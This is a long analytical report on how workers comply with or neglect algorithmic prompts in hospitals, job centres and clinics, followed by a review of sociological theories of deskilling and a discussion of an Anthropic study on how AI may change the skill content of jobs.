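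Hospital X linked the alert directly to its electronic patient record. Staff saw a prompt to verify the diagnosis, and confirming it brought up the next steps, such as a urine test within 24 hours and a discussion with a kidney or critical care specialist within 12 hours. Previously, a doctor would have had to suspect the injury, decide which tests to order and judge how urgent they were. Now the software flagged a possible injury and the protocol set the tests and deadlines, so staff only had to answer yes or no. Bailey and colleagues accept that this worked tolerably well for false alarms, since anyone able to read the data would probably give the same answer.

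Patients whom the software missed were a harder problem. The hospital expected about 40 possible cases a day among some 200 blood samples, and staff received prompts only about those. When the software missed a case, someone who knew the patient had to suspect kidney injury unprompted, but different people often ordered the blood test, took the sample and read the result. Hospital X tried to cover this gap by adding kidney injury to the checklist for the short meetings that wards held twice a day. The meetings worked better on some wards than others, and wards struggled to find someone with the time and expertise to lead them.

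Hospital Y had weaker computer systems and two specialist nurses. It wrote its own algorithm, designed to miss no cases, which meant more false alarms, and the nurses checked every alert before telling the ward. If no earlier blood result was available, a nurse could decide that searching for one was unnecessary, that it was worth the effort, or that the patient was ill enough to need treatment without one.

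Bailey and colleagues clearly prefer Hospital Y's arrangement, where a person with relevant expertise stood between the software and the wards. But their study does not compare patient outcomes, and its account of the nurses' choices about missing results describes hypothetical scenarios. Hospital Y also depended on two people who could not be everywhere at once. The study is more convincing on accountability. If a patient dies, a lawyer can examine the time-stamped prompts and how staff responded to them, but there is no such record for a case the software missed.

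### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Before 2014, Polish law gave priority for training, subsidised jobs and similar help to groups such as the long-term unemployed. Together these groups covered about 90% of unemployed people, but there was money to help only a small fraction of them, so staff at local job centres had wide discretion over whom to help. The government criticised the results as arbitrary and inconsistent between areas, and introduced software that sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles.

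People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the total, could not use any of the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. They had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

The software calculated the profile from 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite 2015 ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the rate below 4%. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so most presumably knew how to do it.

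Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation but had to justify any change in writing. The screen also displayed a highlighted warning that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in 2015 most interviews lasted no more than four minutes, or 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Spending one minute on a justification would have lengthened a four-minute interview by a quarter.

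The ministry never tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work, whereas formulas in Meehl's tradition predict outcomes and often judge people better than professionals do. The counsellors' restraint might have been sensible if the ministry's formula had also judged people better than they did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that officials adjusted the scoring to place 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Officials later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which they expected to reclassify more than a tenth of unemployed people. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless for their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

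Even so, the override rate exaggerates how far counsellors deferred to the software, because they could influence the profile before the software calculated it. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor told researchers that she chose "too much competition" if the person's only problem was having no address, and poor job-search and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Another way to handle such cases was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that counsellors critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it.

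This kind of workaround preserves the counsellor's discretion but hides it. An open override at least leaves a written reason that a supervisor can read. A counsellor who picks the answer that produces the desired profile leaves a record of agreement with the computer. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

The government withdrew the system in 2019 for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than a minister, should have specified the personal data that profiling could use.

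### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment, so many American hospitals use software that searches patients' records for signs of it. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes what she said she could do next.

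As Beebe understood the rules, a nurse had to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient. She needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She therefore drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. Beebe said that knowing what was right for a patient and being unable to act on it caused her "moral distress."

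The medical center disputed her description. It said that it recommended the blood test after an alert but did not require it, and that it would discipline a nurse for an override only if the decision blatantly violated standards of care. It also said that a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. Even by this account, a nurse has to make an extra phone call to disagree with the alert. And if an experienced nurse believes that an override could lead to a disciplinary hearing, that belief restricts her about as much as a real rule would.

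The case shows that Beebe had information she considered decisive and no easy way to act on it. The negative test doesn't prove that drawing blood was a mistake, because a hospital may reasonably test several patients without sepsis to find one who has it.

A survey by the union National Nurses United suggests that such situations occur elsewhere. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 31% said they were not allowed to override the AI, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor to do so. These two groups make up about 16% of all the nurses surveyed. Nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, so the share among all nurses could well be lower.

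Some nurses refuse to act on an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. He was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when a sepsis flag appeared, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart then examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them prescribed a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The software had only flagged possible sepsis. The order to give fluids came from the protocol and a senior colleague, and it was reversed only when a doctor stepped in.

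There is a good case for making staff respond to these alerts. The American Medical Association reports on a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic ordered nearly two hours sooner than when staff did not. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staff may still have confirmed the most obvious cases fastest, and they would have treated those cases quickly anyway.

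### When workers ignore the machine

People do not always follow the prompts they receive. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Ignoring an alert can be good or bad judgement. Bailey and colleagues suggest that clinicians who bypass an irritating alert may be actively assessing its credibility rather than acting out of fatigue. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode 77% of alerts about allergies and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 92% of the allergy ones appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The habit of dismissing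 allergy alerts, usually correctly, may have carried over to alerts that mattered.

Workers outside medicine also resist algorithms. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) reports fieldwork in online newsrooms, where software tracked how many people read each article, and in criminal courts, where software scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In both places, staff limited the tools' influence by dragging their feet, gaming them or criticising them openly. Many judges and prosecutors mostly ignored the risk scores.

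In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history or on particular risk factors. That may be a fair criticism or an excuse for ignoring the algorithm, and we would need to know what later happened to the children to tell which.

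People with more authority can show the same indifference to sepsis alerts. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that rapid response nurses at Duke University Hospital passed on an algorithm's warnings to doctors, who were sometimes uninterested or suspicious. When the doctors asked why a patient needed attention, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm. Beebe also had difficulty understanding her alert, but unlike the Duke doctors, she felt obliged to act on it.

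The largest recent example of neglect is TRICORDER, a British trial of a stethoscope with AI software. The device makes a 15-second recording during a heart examination, and three algorithms then give yes-or-no predictions for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 family practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. The practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

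The doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with 701,933 registered patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the device added steps to routine care and fitted badly with the electronic record system.

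Patients whom doctors examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, but this comparison was not randomised, and doctors may have used the device when they already suspected heart trouble. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. That may be acceptable for a screening test, but each false alarm means more work for the practice and worry for the patient.

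### Conditions for compliance and for neglect

These cases are easier to reconcile by comparing the work and risk of following the machine with those of departing from it.

| | To follow the machine | To depart from it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Accept the profile | Write a justification, knowing that the system logs the change | Counsellors accepted |
| Sepsis alert, as Beebe understood the rules | Draw blood | Get a doctor's approval and risk discipline | Beebe complied |
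| Drug alerts | Reconsider the prescription | Dismiss the alert, sometimes with a reason | Doctors often overrode |
| AI stethoscope | Fetch the device and make a recording | Do nothing | Most practices used it little or stopped |

Workers are likely to comply when the software brings up the case automatically, accepting its answer finishes the task, and a superior may question any other answer. They are likely to neglect the software when they have to start it themselves, or when it interrupts a task they can finish by dismissing it. Requiring a reason does little to prevent neglect if any phrase is accepted and nobody reads it. Authority also matters, since the Polish counsellors and Beebe worried about supervisors, while a doctor who dismisses a drug alert is usually exercising a right that colleagues recognise.

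The comparison covers different jobs in different countries, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one of these conditions. The blocked-prescription trial comes closest, since it randomly made it harder to depart from the prompt, and more doctors then followed it. *How Context Matters* (2025), which returns to the Polish case, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A job centre that stopped requiring a written justification but kept 234 people per counsellor might therefore see little change.

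This explanation depends little on the machine's accuracy. Polish counsellors accepted over 96% of the results from a formula that was not designed to make predictions, and British doctors neglected a device whose algorithms all had regulatory approval. Workers can respond to accuracy, as doctors did when they dismissed needless allergy alerts, but they first need a chance to learn when the machine is wrong. A Polish counsellor who met some clients only twice a year had little chance to learn this.

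Algorithmic prompts can lead to compliance or neglect, but they can also help workers examine other information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether American child protection workers could use an algorithm when deciding which families to investigate. With the algorithm, child injuries fell by 29%, and workers got better at examining the other information it brought to their attention. Because access was random, the improvement can't be due to more careful workers choosing to use the tool, though a similar choice might explain the stethoscope's higher detection rates.

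## Sociological accounts of deskilling and lost discretion

Employers replaced workers' own decisions with written instructions long before software prompts existed. Sociologists have argued for a century about why employers do this and what workers lose.

"Deskilling" can refer to three different losses. A person loses skill when they can no longer do something they once did well. A job loses skill when it stops requiring something it used to require, whatever the worker can do. A worker loses control when somebody else decides the method, the pace or the result. For example, a family doctor with twenty years' experience might join an insurer and spend the first day ticking boxes on the asthma guideline. The new job needs much less skill than running a practice, and the doctor controls little of it. The doctor's own skill is still intact at that point, but it may not be after five years.

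### Rules, efficiency and scientific management

Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922) explains the spread of rules mainly by their usefulness. He called a decision formally rational when the decision-maker applies general rules or calculations, so that anyone who knows them can predict the result. A decision is substantively rational when its result serves some value, such as health or fairness. Refusing the asthma patient because of the three-month rule is formally rational, but it may leave someone who needs a specialist without one.

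Weber argued that states and large companies have to settle thousands of similar cases, and that the people who deal with them want to be able to predict the decisions. Trained officials who work from files and general rules can decide quickly and consistently, which a local notable who decides by favour cannot do. Weber also mentioned the picture of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees and gives out a verdict with reasons. Lawyers angrily rejected this picture, and he suspected this was because thoroughly bureaucratic courts would come close to it. His evidence came from comparing administrations across history, which can show which kinds lasted but not how much better their decisions were.

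Weber's theory explains a loss of control but not a loss of skill. The officials he describes obey rules, but they are experts who have passed examinations and made a career of the work. On this view, the doctor at the insurer gives up discretion, and patients get decisions that do not depend on which doctor reviews the case.

Later sociologists objected that Weber treated all rules alike. Alvin Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) describes an American gypsum plant where workers and managers both supported the safety rules, workers resented the absence rules management had imposed, and everyone ignored the smoking ban. Who makes a rule, and for whose benefit, seems to affect whether people experience it as a loss.

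Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had trained as a machinist, wanted to make manual work calculable. He believed that machinists deliberately worked slowly, and that their bosses could not stop them because the machinists knew more about the work. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) describes the experiments Taylor ran in response. A machinist cutting metal on a lathe had to make about a dozen choices, such as the depth of the cut, the speed and the shape of the tool. Starting in 1880, Taylor spent 26 years testing these choices, varying one at a time while holding the others constant. He recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and put the results on a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the tests instead of relying on their own experience.

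Taylor (1911) wrote in *Principles of Scientific Management* that management should aim for "maximum prosperity" for both employer and employee. Some work was certainly wasteful. According to OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, Frank Gilbreth, another pioneer of scientific management, learned three ways to lay bricks as an apprentice in 1885, though one would have been enough.

Taylor gave a committee of Congress two reasons why managers, and not workers, should study the work. Many workers had the brains for it but lacked the time and money, since one man has to work while another watches and times him, and a worker who found a quicker method would keep it secret. An employer could solve the first problem by paying workers to do the studying. Braverman found a further reason in Taylor's earlier book *Shop Management*, which said that the system would reach its full potential only when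 almost all the machines were run by men of "smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper.

Taylor's evidence was also weaker than he claimed. In his most famous demonstration, a labourer almost quadrupled the pig iron he loaded in a day. Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked the records in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974) and found that Taylor had embellished much of the story.

### The separation of planning from doing

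Braverman, a coppersmith and steelworker before he became a publisher, built Taylor's principles into a theory of work under capitalism. In his theory, a wage buys hours of a person's capacity to work, not a fixed amount of work. How much gets done in those hours depends on who decides the method and the pace, and managers have to leave much of that to the workers as long as the workers know the job better. An employer who wants more work for the same wage therefore has a reason to acquire their knowledge.

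Dividing the work also makes it cheaper. The mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that someone who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, whereas an employer who splits the job can pay for only the skill each part needs. Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests that each take six minutes to review, and a doctor costs $90 an hour and a clerk $30. Having doctors review everything costs $900. Having clerks review all 100 using a guideline and pass the 20 hardest to a doctor costs $480. Competing insurers will then find it hard to keep paying $900.

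Braverman drew three principles from Taylor. Managers gather workers' knowledge and reduce it to rules. They move all planning into a separate department, a step Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. And they use their monopoly of this knowledge to control each step of the work, telling workers in advance what to do, how to do it and how long to take. The invented insurer did roughly this when it interviewed its reviewers, turned their answers into criteria and counted the ticks. Braverman argued that employers can divide mental work in the same way, so he expected office work to be deskilled as factory work had been.

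Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which instructions on a punched tape guide a machine that cuts metal. Previously, one machinist read the drawing, planned the cuts and made them. Under numerical control, a programmer planned every cut at a desk, a typist punched the tape, and an operator loaded the machine and watched it. In one survey of companies, training a conventional machinist cost about twelve times as much as training an operator for the new machines. He took this to mean that an operator needed four months of training instead of the machinist's four years.

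He also had to deal with official statistics that appeared to show work becoming more skilled as "semi-skilled" operatives replaced unskilled labourers. This rise depended on a definition. In the 1930s Alba Edwards, an official at the US Census Bureau, classed everyone who tended a machine as an operative, and people reading the figures usually ranked operatives above labourers. A truck driver thus counted as more skilled than a man who could harness and drive a team of horses. In a study of final assembly at a large car company, 65% of the supposedly semi-skilled workers had learned their jobs in less than a month.

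This is a strong criticism of the evidence that skill was rising, but it does not establish that skill was falling. Critics have also complained that Braverman neglected new skills, workers' resistance and gentler styles of management, as John Bellamy Foster notes in his introduction to the 1998 edition. Braverman also relied heavily on what engineers and managers expected of the new machines, so his case needed to be checked against what happened once the machines were in use.

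### Numerical control on the shop floor

The historian David Noble provided that check in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) by interviewing the engineers who had automated machine tools and visiting the factories that used them.

He found that the engineers had devised two methods. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Replaying the tape made identical parts, so every copy still depended on the machinist's skill. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements mathematically from the drawing, so the tape no longer depended on a machinist's performance.

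Numerical control caught on and record-playback did not, partly because managers wanted control, Noble argued. A consulting engineer at General Electric told him that record-playback let the machinist control the speeds, the number of cuts and the output. Someone who attended a demonstration of it said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Two shop managers in Connecticut gave Noble one technical reason after another why operators could not write their own programs. After he had answered them all, one manager admitted that they did not want the operators to do it.

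Noble acknowledged other reasons. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and paid for more than a hundred of the machines. It also wanted aircraft parts with shapes too complex for record-playback, so managers had little choice of method for those parts. The desire for control better explains what they did with simpler parts and why they kept operators away from the programming.

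The machines deskilled their operators less than managers had hoped or Braverman had feared. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to notice problems and correct the cut. Many companies put unskilled people on the machines, found that a crash could wreck very expensive equipment, and soon upgraded the job. Operators had a dial for overriding the programmed speed, and in some shops Noble found all the dials at 70% or 80% because the operators were setting their own pace. Managers responded by programming the machines at 130% or by locking the dials, but with the dials locked, operators couldn't make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

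The dial is much like the Change button on the insurance reviewer's screen. But people quickly notice a badly cut part, while the insurer may never learn that it wrongly refused a patient. It can therefore discourage overrides for years without seeing the wrongful refusals they would have prevented.

Noble also compared a General Electric plant in Massachusetts with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The plants were similar in size and products and had the same types of computer-controlled machine. General Electric did not let operators edit the programs. At Kongsberg, all the operators learned programming and routinely edited the programs, and a programmer there told Noble that the operator knows best. The Norwegian union was unusually powerful and had its own expert on new data systems. Comparing two factories cannot establish how much the union mattered, but it shows that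 operators of the same kind of machine can have very different jobs.

One American company tried something similar, letting machinists work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule the parts themselves and learn some programming. Morale improved, and absence and scrap declined. The company ended the experiment after a few years, saying it would cost too much in bonuses to extend. The union's representative said the company was losing control of the workforce.

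Noble developed this research into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, records that most academic reviews were positive but that two labour and technology historians had serious objections. David Brody called the approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith thought that Noble neglected economic explanations of innovation.

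B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, disputed the effect on skill in a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He had never seen the new machines succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and in small shops that machinist now planned the cuts as well. He also claimed that about 90% of the machines were in job shops, nearly all of which were small. The journalist James Fallows replied with survey figures from 1983, in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the machines. Kuttner may well have been right about small shops, where nobody could afford a separate planning office, and Noble about large ones.

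### Managers' other strategies and the measurement of skill

Andrew Friedman's *Industry and Labour* (1977) denies that managers always want to separate planning from doing. Friedman contrasted direct control, Taylor's method, with "responsible autonomy", in which the employer gives workers status and latitude and expects them to use both in the firm's interest. Managers tend towards responsible autonomy when workers are well organised or hard to replace. They may also use both strategies at once. An insurer, for example, might make clerks follow the criteria but let its secondary reviewers use clinical judgement. The theory can fit almost any case unless someone measures the pressures on managers before looking at what they did, and Friedman later returned to this problem.

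For *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in an engine plant to study why factory workers work as hard as they do. The operators were on piece rates and treated beating the rate as a game, which they called "making out". The game relieved boredom and let them show skill, and it also contributed to production. Burawoy concluded that a little freedom within the rules leads workers to accept the rules. An insurance reviewer who changes one recommendation in fifty may likewise feel in charge of a process that somebody else designed. However, Burawoy's evidence comes from one plant, and a salaried reviewer has no piece-rate game to play.

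Kenneth Spenner's *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983) reviewed the evidence on whether jobs in general have lost skill, a question Friedman and Burawoy had left open. Case studies of single trades often reported a decline, while studies of the whole workforce mostly found little net change or a slight rise. There was much less information about workers' control over their jobs than about how complex the jobs were.

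Both sets of findings can be correct. Suppose an insurer has 80 clerks, whose jobs rate 4 on a ten-point skill scale, and 20 analysts, whose jobs rate 8. The average is 4.8. New software reduces the clerks' jobs to 3, and the insurer reorganises until it has 60 clerks and 40 analysts. The average rises to 5.0, although every remaining clerk now has a less skilled job. Braverman compared such averages to a statistician with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water, who is comfortable on average. A rising average therefore doesn't refute the claim that particular jobs are getting worse, but Braverman needed better figures than he had to support the broader claim that work as a whole is losing skill.

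Case studies also have problems. Paul Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) criticised the theory, evidence and methods behind the deskilling thesis, using computerised clerical work as its main example. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) describes how studies of clerks can mislead because clerks differ a lot and the line between them and the next occupation up can move. If an insurer gives its ten most experienced clerks the title of analyst, the remaining clerks look less skilled than last year's clerks even though nobody's work has changed.

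Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws on years of research in paper mills and offices. Mill operators who had once judged pulp by its feel and smell now sat in control rooms and worked from numbers on a screen. They were losing that skill and needed to learn to reason about a process they could no longer touch. Zuboff calls having a machine take over the action "automating". She points out that the same machine can also "informate", or produce a record of the process that people can learn from.

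Zuboff also studied clerks who handled dental insurance claims, and asked them to draw their jobs before and after computerisation. The later drawings mostly showed isolated people. Their employer had automated the work but done little to informate it. An insurer that uses confirmation review could do better by showing each reviewer which refusals were later reversed on appeal and what happened to the patients. But Zuboff found managers reluctant to share information that had set them apart from their staff, and managers could also use the same record to monitor reviewers.

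### Doctors and the authors of their rules

Marie Haug's *Deprofessionalization: An Alternate Hypothesis for the Future* (1973) challenged the view that professions were an exception to all this because, for example, only other doctors could judge a doctor's work. Haug argued that a profession's standing rests on exclusive knowledge, the public's trust in its motives and authority over clients. She expected all three to weaken because the public was becoming better educated and more willing to challenge experts, and because computers would store what only professionals had known and make it available to anyone.

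Haug's claim about computers has held up well, since patients can now look up almost anything a doctor might tell them. But Kant's point about rules still applies, because a patient who finds the insurer's criteria may not know whether palpitations count as an intolerance. Haug's thesis also explains little about the reviewer. It predicted that authority would pass from doctors to their clients, but in utilization review the insurer has gained it, and the patient has no more than before.

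Eliot Freidson replied, in *The Reorganization of the Medical Profession* (1985) and other works, that doctors had kept their power as a profession while dividing into layers. An administrative elite runs the organisations in which doctors work. A knowledge elite does the research and writes the standards. Ordinary practitioners follow the standards and answer to both. If so, a family doctor can lose a great deal of control to other doctors without the profession losing any.

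Freidson's argument describes guideline review quite well, provided that doctors write the guideline. The Swedish family doctors who complained of rigid recommendations were objecting largely to rules from within medicine. The argument is less reassuring when the knowledge elite works for an insurer or a software company, since these doctors share the profession's training but may not share its priorities. And if software derives its recommendations from thousands of past decisions, the doctors who made those decisions did not know they were setting a standard.

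Paul Adler and Seok-Woo Kwon, in *The Mutation of Professionalism as a Contested Diffusion Process* (2013), regard clinical guidelines as part of a change in what it means to be a professional. The older ideal is a doctor who answers mostly to their own conscience. Guidelines reflect a more collective ideal, in which doctors examine each other's practice and share responsibility for results. Doctors contest this change, and whether a guideline spreads depends on their attitudes, their colleagues and their organisation. On this view, doctors who give up some individual discretion can still exercise judgement together when they write and revise the rules.

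Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) describes a comparable case at NUMMI, a car factory in California run jointly by General Motors and Toyota, where teams of workers timed each other with stopwatches and wrote the standard procedure for their own jobs. They used Taylor's technique without accepting that only management has the time and money for it. The tasks remained short and repetitive, so the workers gained much more control over the rules than over how they spent each minute of the day. An insurer could do the same by letting its reviewers rewrite the three-month criterion after seeing it fail.

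### Officials and the designers of their systems

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Lipsky argued that their decisions, added together, are the policy that citizens receive. These workers have discretion because the situations they face are too varied for instructions to cover and because supervisors cannot watch them. They also have far more clients than they can serve properly, so they ration their time, simplify, favour the clients most likely to succeed, and fall back on stereotypes.

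Workers therefore use much of this discretion to cope with their workload, and only some of it to judge what a client needs. A rule that removes it may somewhat reduce the worker's control but help the client whom the worker would have put at the back of the queue. It may equally leave the worker with the same queue and fewer ways to help, as happened to the Polish counsellors.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced how computers changed such work in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter the facts into a computer that structures or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design the system, manage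 it or answer the public's questions.

By the last stage the case officer has lost nearly all discretion, but the agency has not, because someone still has to turn the law into software. If students who live away from home get a larger grant, a programmer or legal adviser has to decide whether a student who goes home every weekend counts as living away. That decision then applies to every student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in equal treatment and freedom from officials' whims, but they worried that the system would be rigid in unusual cases and that designers were in effect making law without the supervision that lawmakers receive.

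Their account fits decisions made in large numbers about facts that a computer can store, and they did not expect it to cover teaching or policing. Aurélien Buffat's *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015) adds that technology is only one influence on discretion, and that it can give front-line workers new resources as well as restrict them. The Polish profiling system was formally screen-level, yet counsellors kept some discretion by choosing which answers to enter. An insurer's confirmation review lies between the screen-level and system-level types. The software decides the case, as in a system-level bureaucracy, but the law or the insurer's own policy still requires an official at the screen.

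### What the insurance reviewer loses

As the doctor who joined the insurer moves from reviewing open files to following guidelines and then to confirming machine outputs, each kind of loss would show up in different evidence.

| Loss | How it would show | Accounts that explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in the job | The insurer can fill the post with someone who has a few weeks' training | Babbage and Braverman: cheaper labour |
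| Control over the work | The doctor sees that the rule is wrong for a patient but cannot act on it | Weber: predictable decisions; Braverman and Noble: managers' power; Freidson: a medical elite; Bovens and Zouridis: system designers |
| Skill in the person | With the whole file and no recommendation, the doctor decides worse than five years ago | None in detail; Braverman and Zuboff describe jobs that no longer give practice |

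The accounts of lost control are compatible. The insurer may want consistent decisions, as Weber would expect, and also want to know who is approving too much, as Braverman would expect. One way to tell these motives apart is to see what the insurer does when they conflict. If reviewers who can change the criteria turn out to be more consistent and cost no more, an insurer that still refuses to let reviewers change them probably values control for its own sake, much like the company that cancelled its successful experiment with machinists.

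Sociologists have written least about the skill of individual workers. They mostly studied jobs, and a job that requires little skill does not prove that the people doing it have lost any. The machinists in the factories Noble studied kept their skill partly because the machines often went wrong. Finding out whether a reviewer has lost skill requires testing the same person's unaided decisions over time, as medical researchers have begun to do with doctors who use AI.

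Reviewers can lose skill or discretion, and a remedy for one loss can do harm if the problem is the other. A reviewer who has forgotten how to read a file may make worse decisions if given more discretion, while training will achieve very little for a reviewer who is still skilled but needs a manager's permission for every change.

### AI and the skill that remains

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues estimated how AI might affect the skill in jobs. They began with O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. It does not give the education each task requires, so they trained a model to predict this from the task's description, using the schooling typical of each occupation. A legal secretary's job requires about 12 years of schooling, but the model predicted 17.7 years for one of its tasks, searching for laws and court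 decisions relevant to a case, because the task resembles a lawyer's work.

The tasks people brought to Anthropic's AI model Claude in November 2025 required 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 years for tasks across the American economy. If the tasks brought to Claude disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would on the whole need less education.

The effect varies by occupation. Technical writers would lose tasks such as analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7 years) and keep others such as drawing sketches (13.6 years). Travel agents would no longer plan tours but would still print tickets and collect payments. Managers of rented property would become more skilled on this measure, because the AI would take over record-keeping and leave them the negotiations. Appel and colleagues note that, under a theory by the economists David Autor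 and Neil Thompson, travel agents' wages might fall and their employment rise, since more people could do the remaining work. Employers would then make the saving Babbage described, with AI doing the tasks that had required more expensive labour.

The estimate comes from a thought experiment about removing tasks, and nobody has yet observed these jobs changing in this way. Schooling is also an imperfect measure of skill. Appel and colleagues concede that connecting wires to a circuit breaker rates low on their scale, although it takes an electrician's expertise. A task also counts as covered if it appears in the conversations, but in 52% of conversations on Claude's website people were learning from Claude or working through the task with it rather than simply handing it over. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people had since brought Claude a wider range of tasks, and that the average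 conversation involved slightly lower-wage work than before, which may reduce the estimated loss of skill.

The exercise has a more serious gap for confirmation workflows, because it removes a task without adding the work of checking the machine's output. A technical writer whose software proposes revisions still has to decide whether they are right, and that may require most of the 18.7 years of schooling. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors, made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*. He said Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, so human oversight is more valuable there. Whether the writer's job remains skilled then depends on whether the employer allows enough time to check the revisions properly or expects quick approval.

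A person's skill can also become inadequate without declining. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that this is happening in precision medicine, which sorts patients by molecular tests, predicted risks and likely response to treatment. Doctors learn to recognise diseases as fairly stable categories, and with practice these categories shape what they notice. If medicine regroups the patients, a doctor can have every skill the old categories required and still misjudge what a patient needs. Germenis contrasts this with technological deskilling, in which doctors lose an ability because a machine does the task for them.

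The asthma reviewer could face this problem. Some newer drugs for severe asthma work best in patients with a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. A doctor who learned to grade asthma by symptoms and attacks may grade it as well as ever, but can no longer decide who should get the drug from that grade alone.

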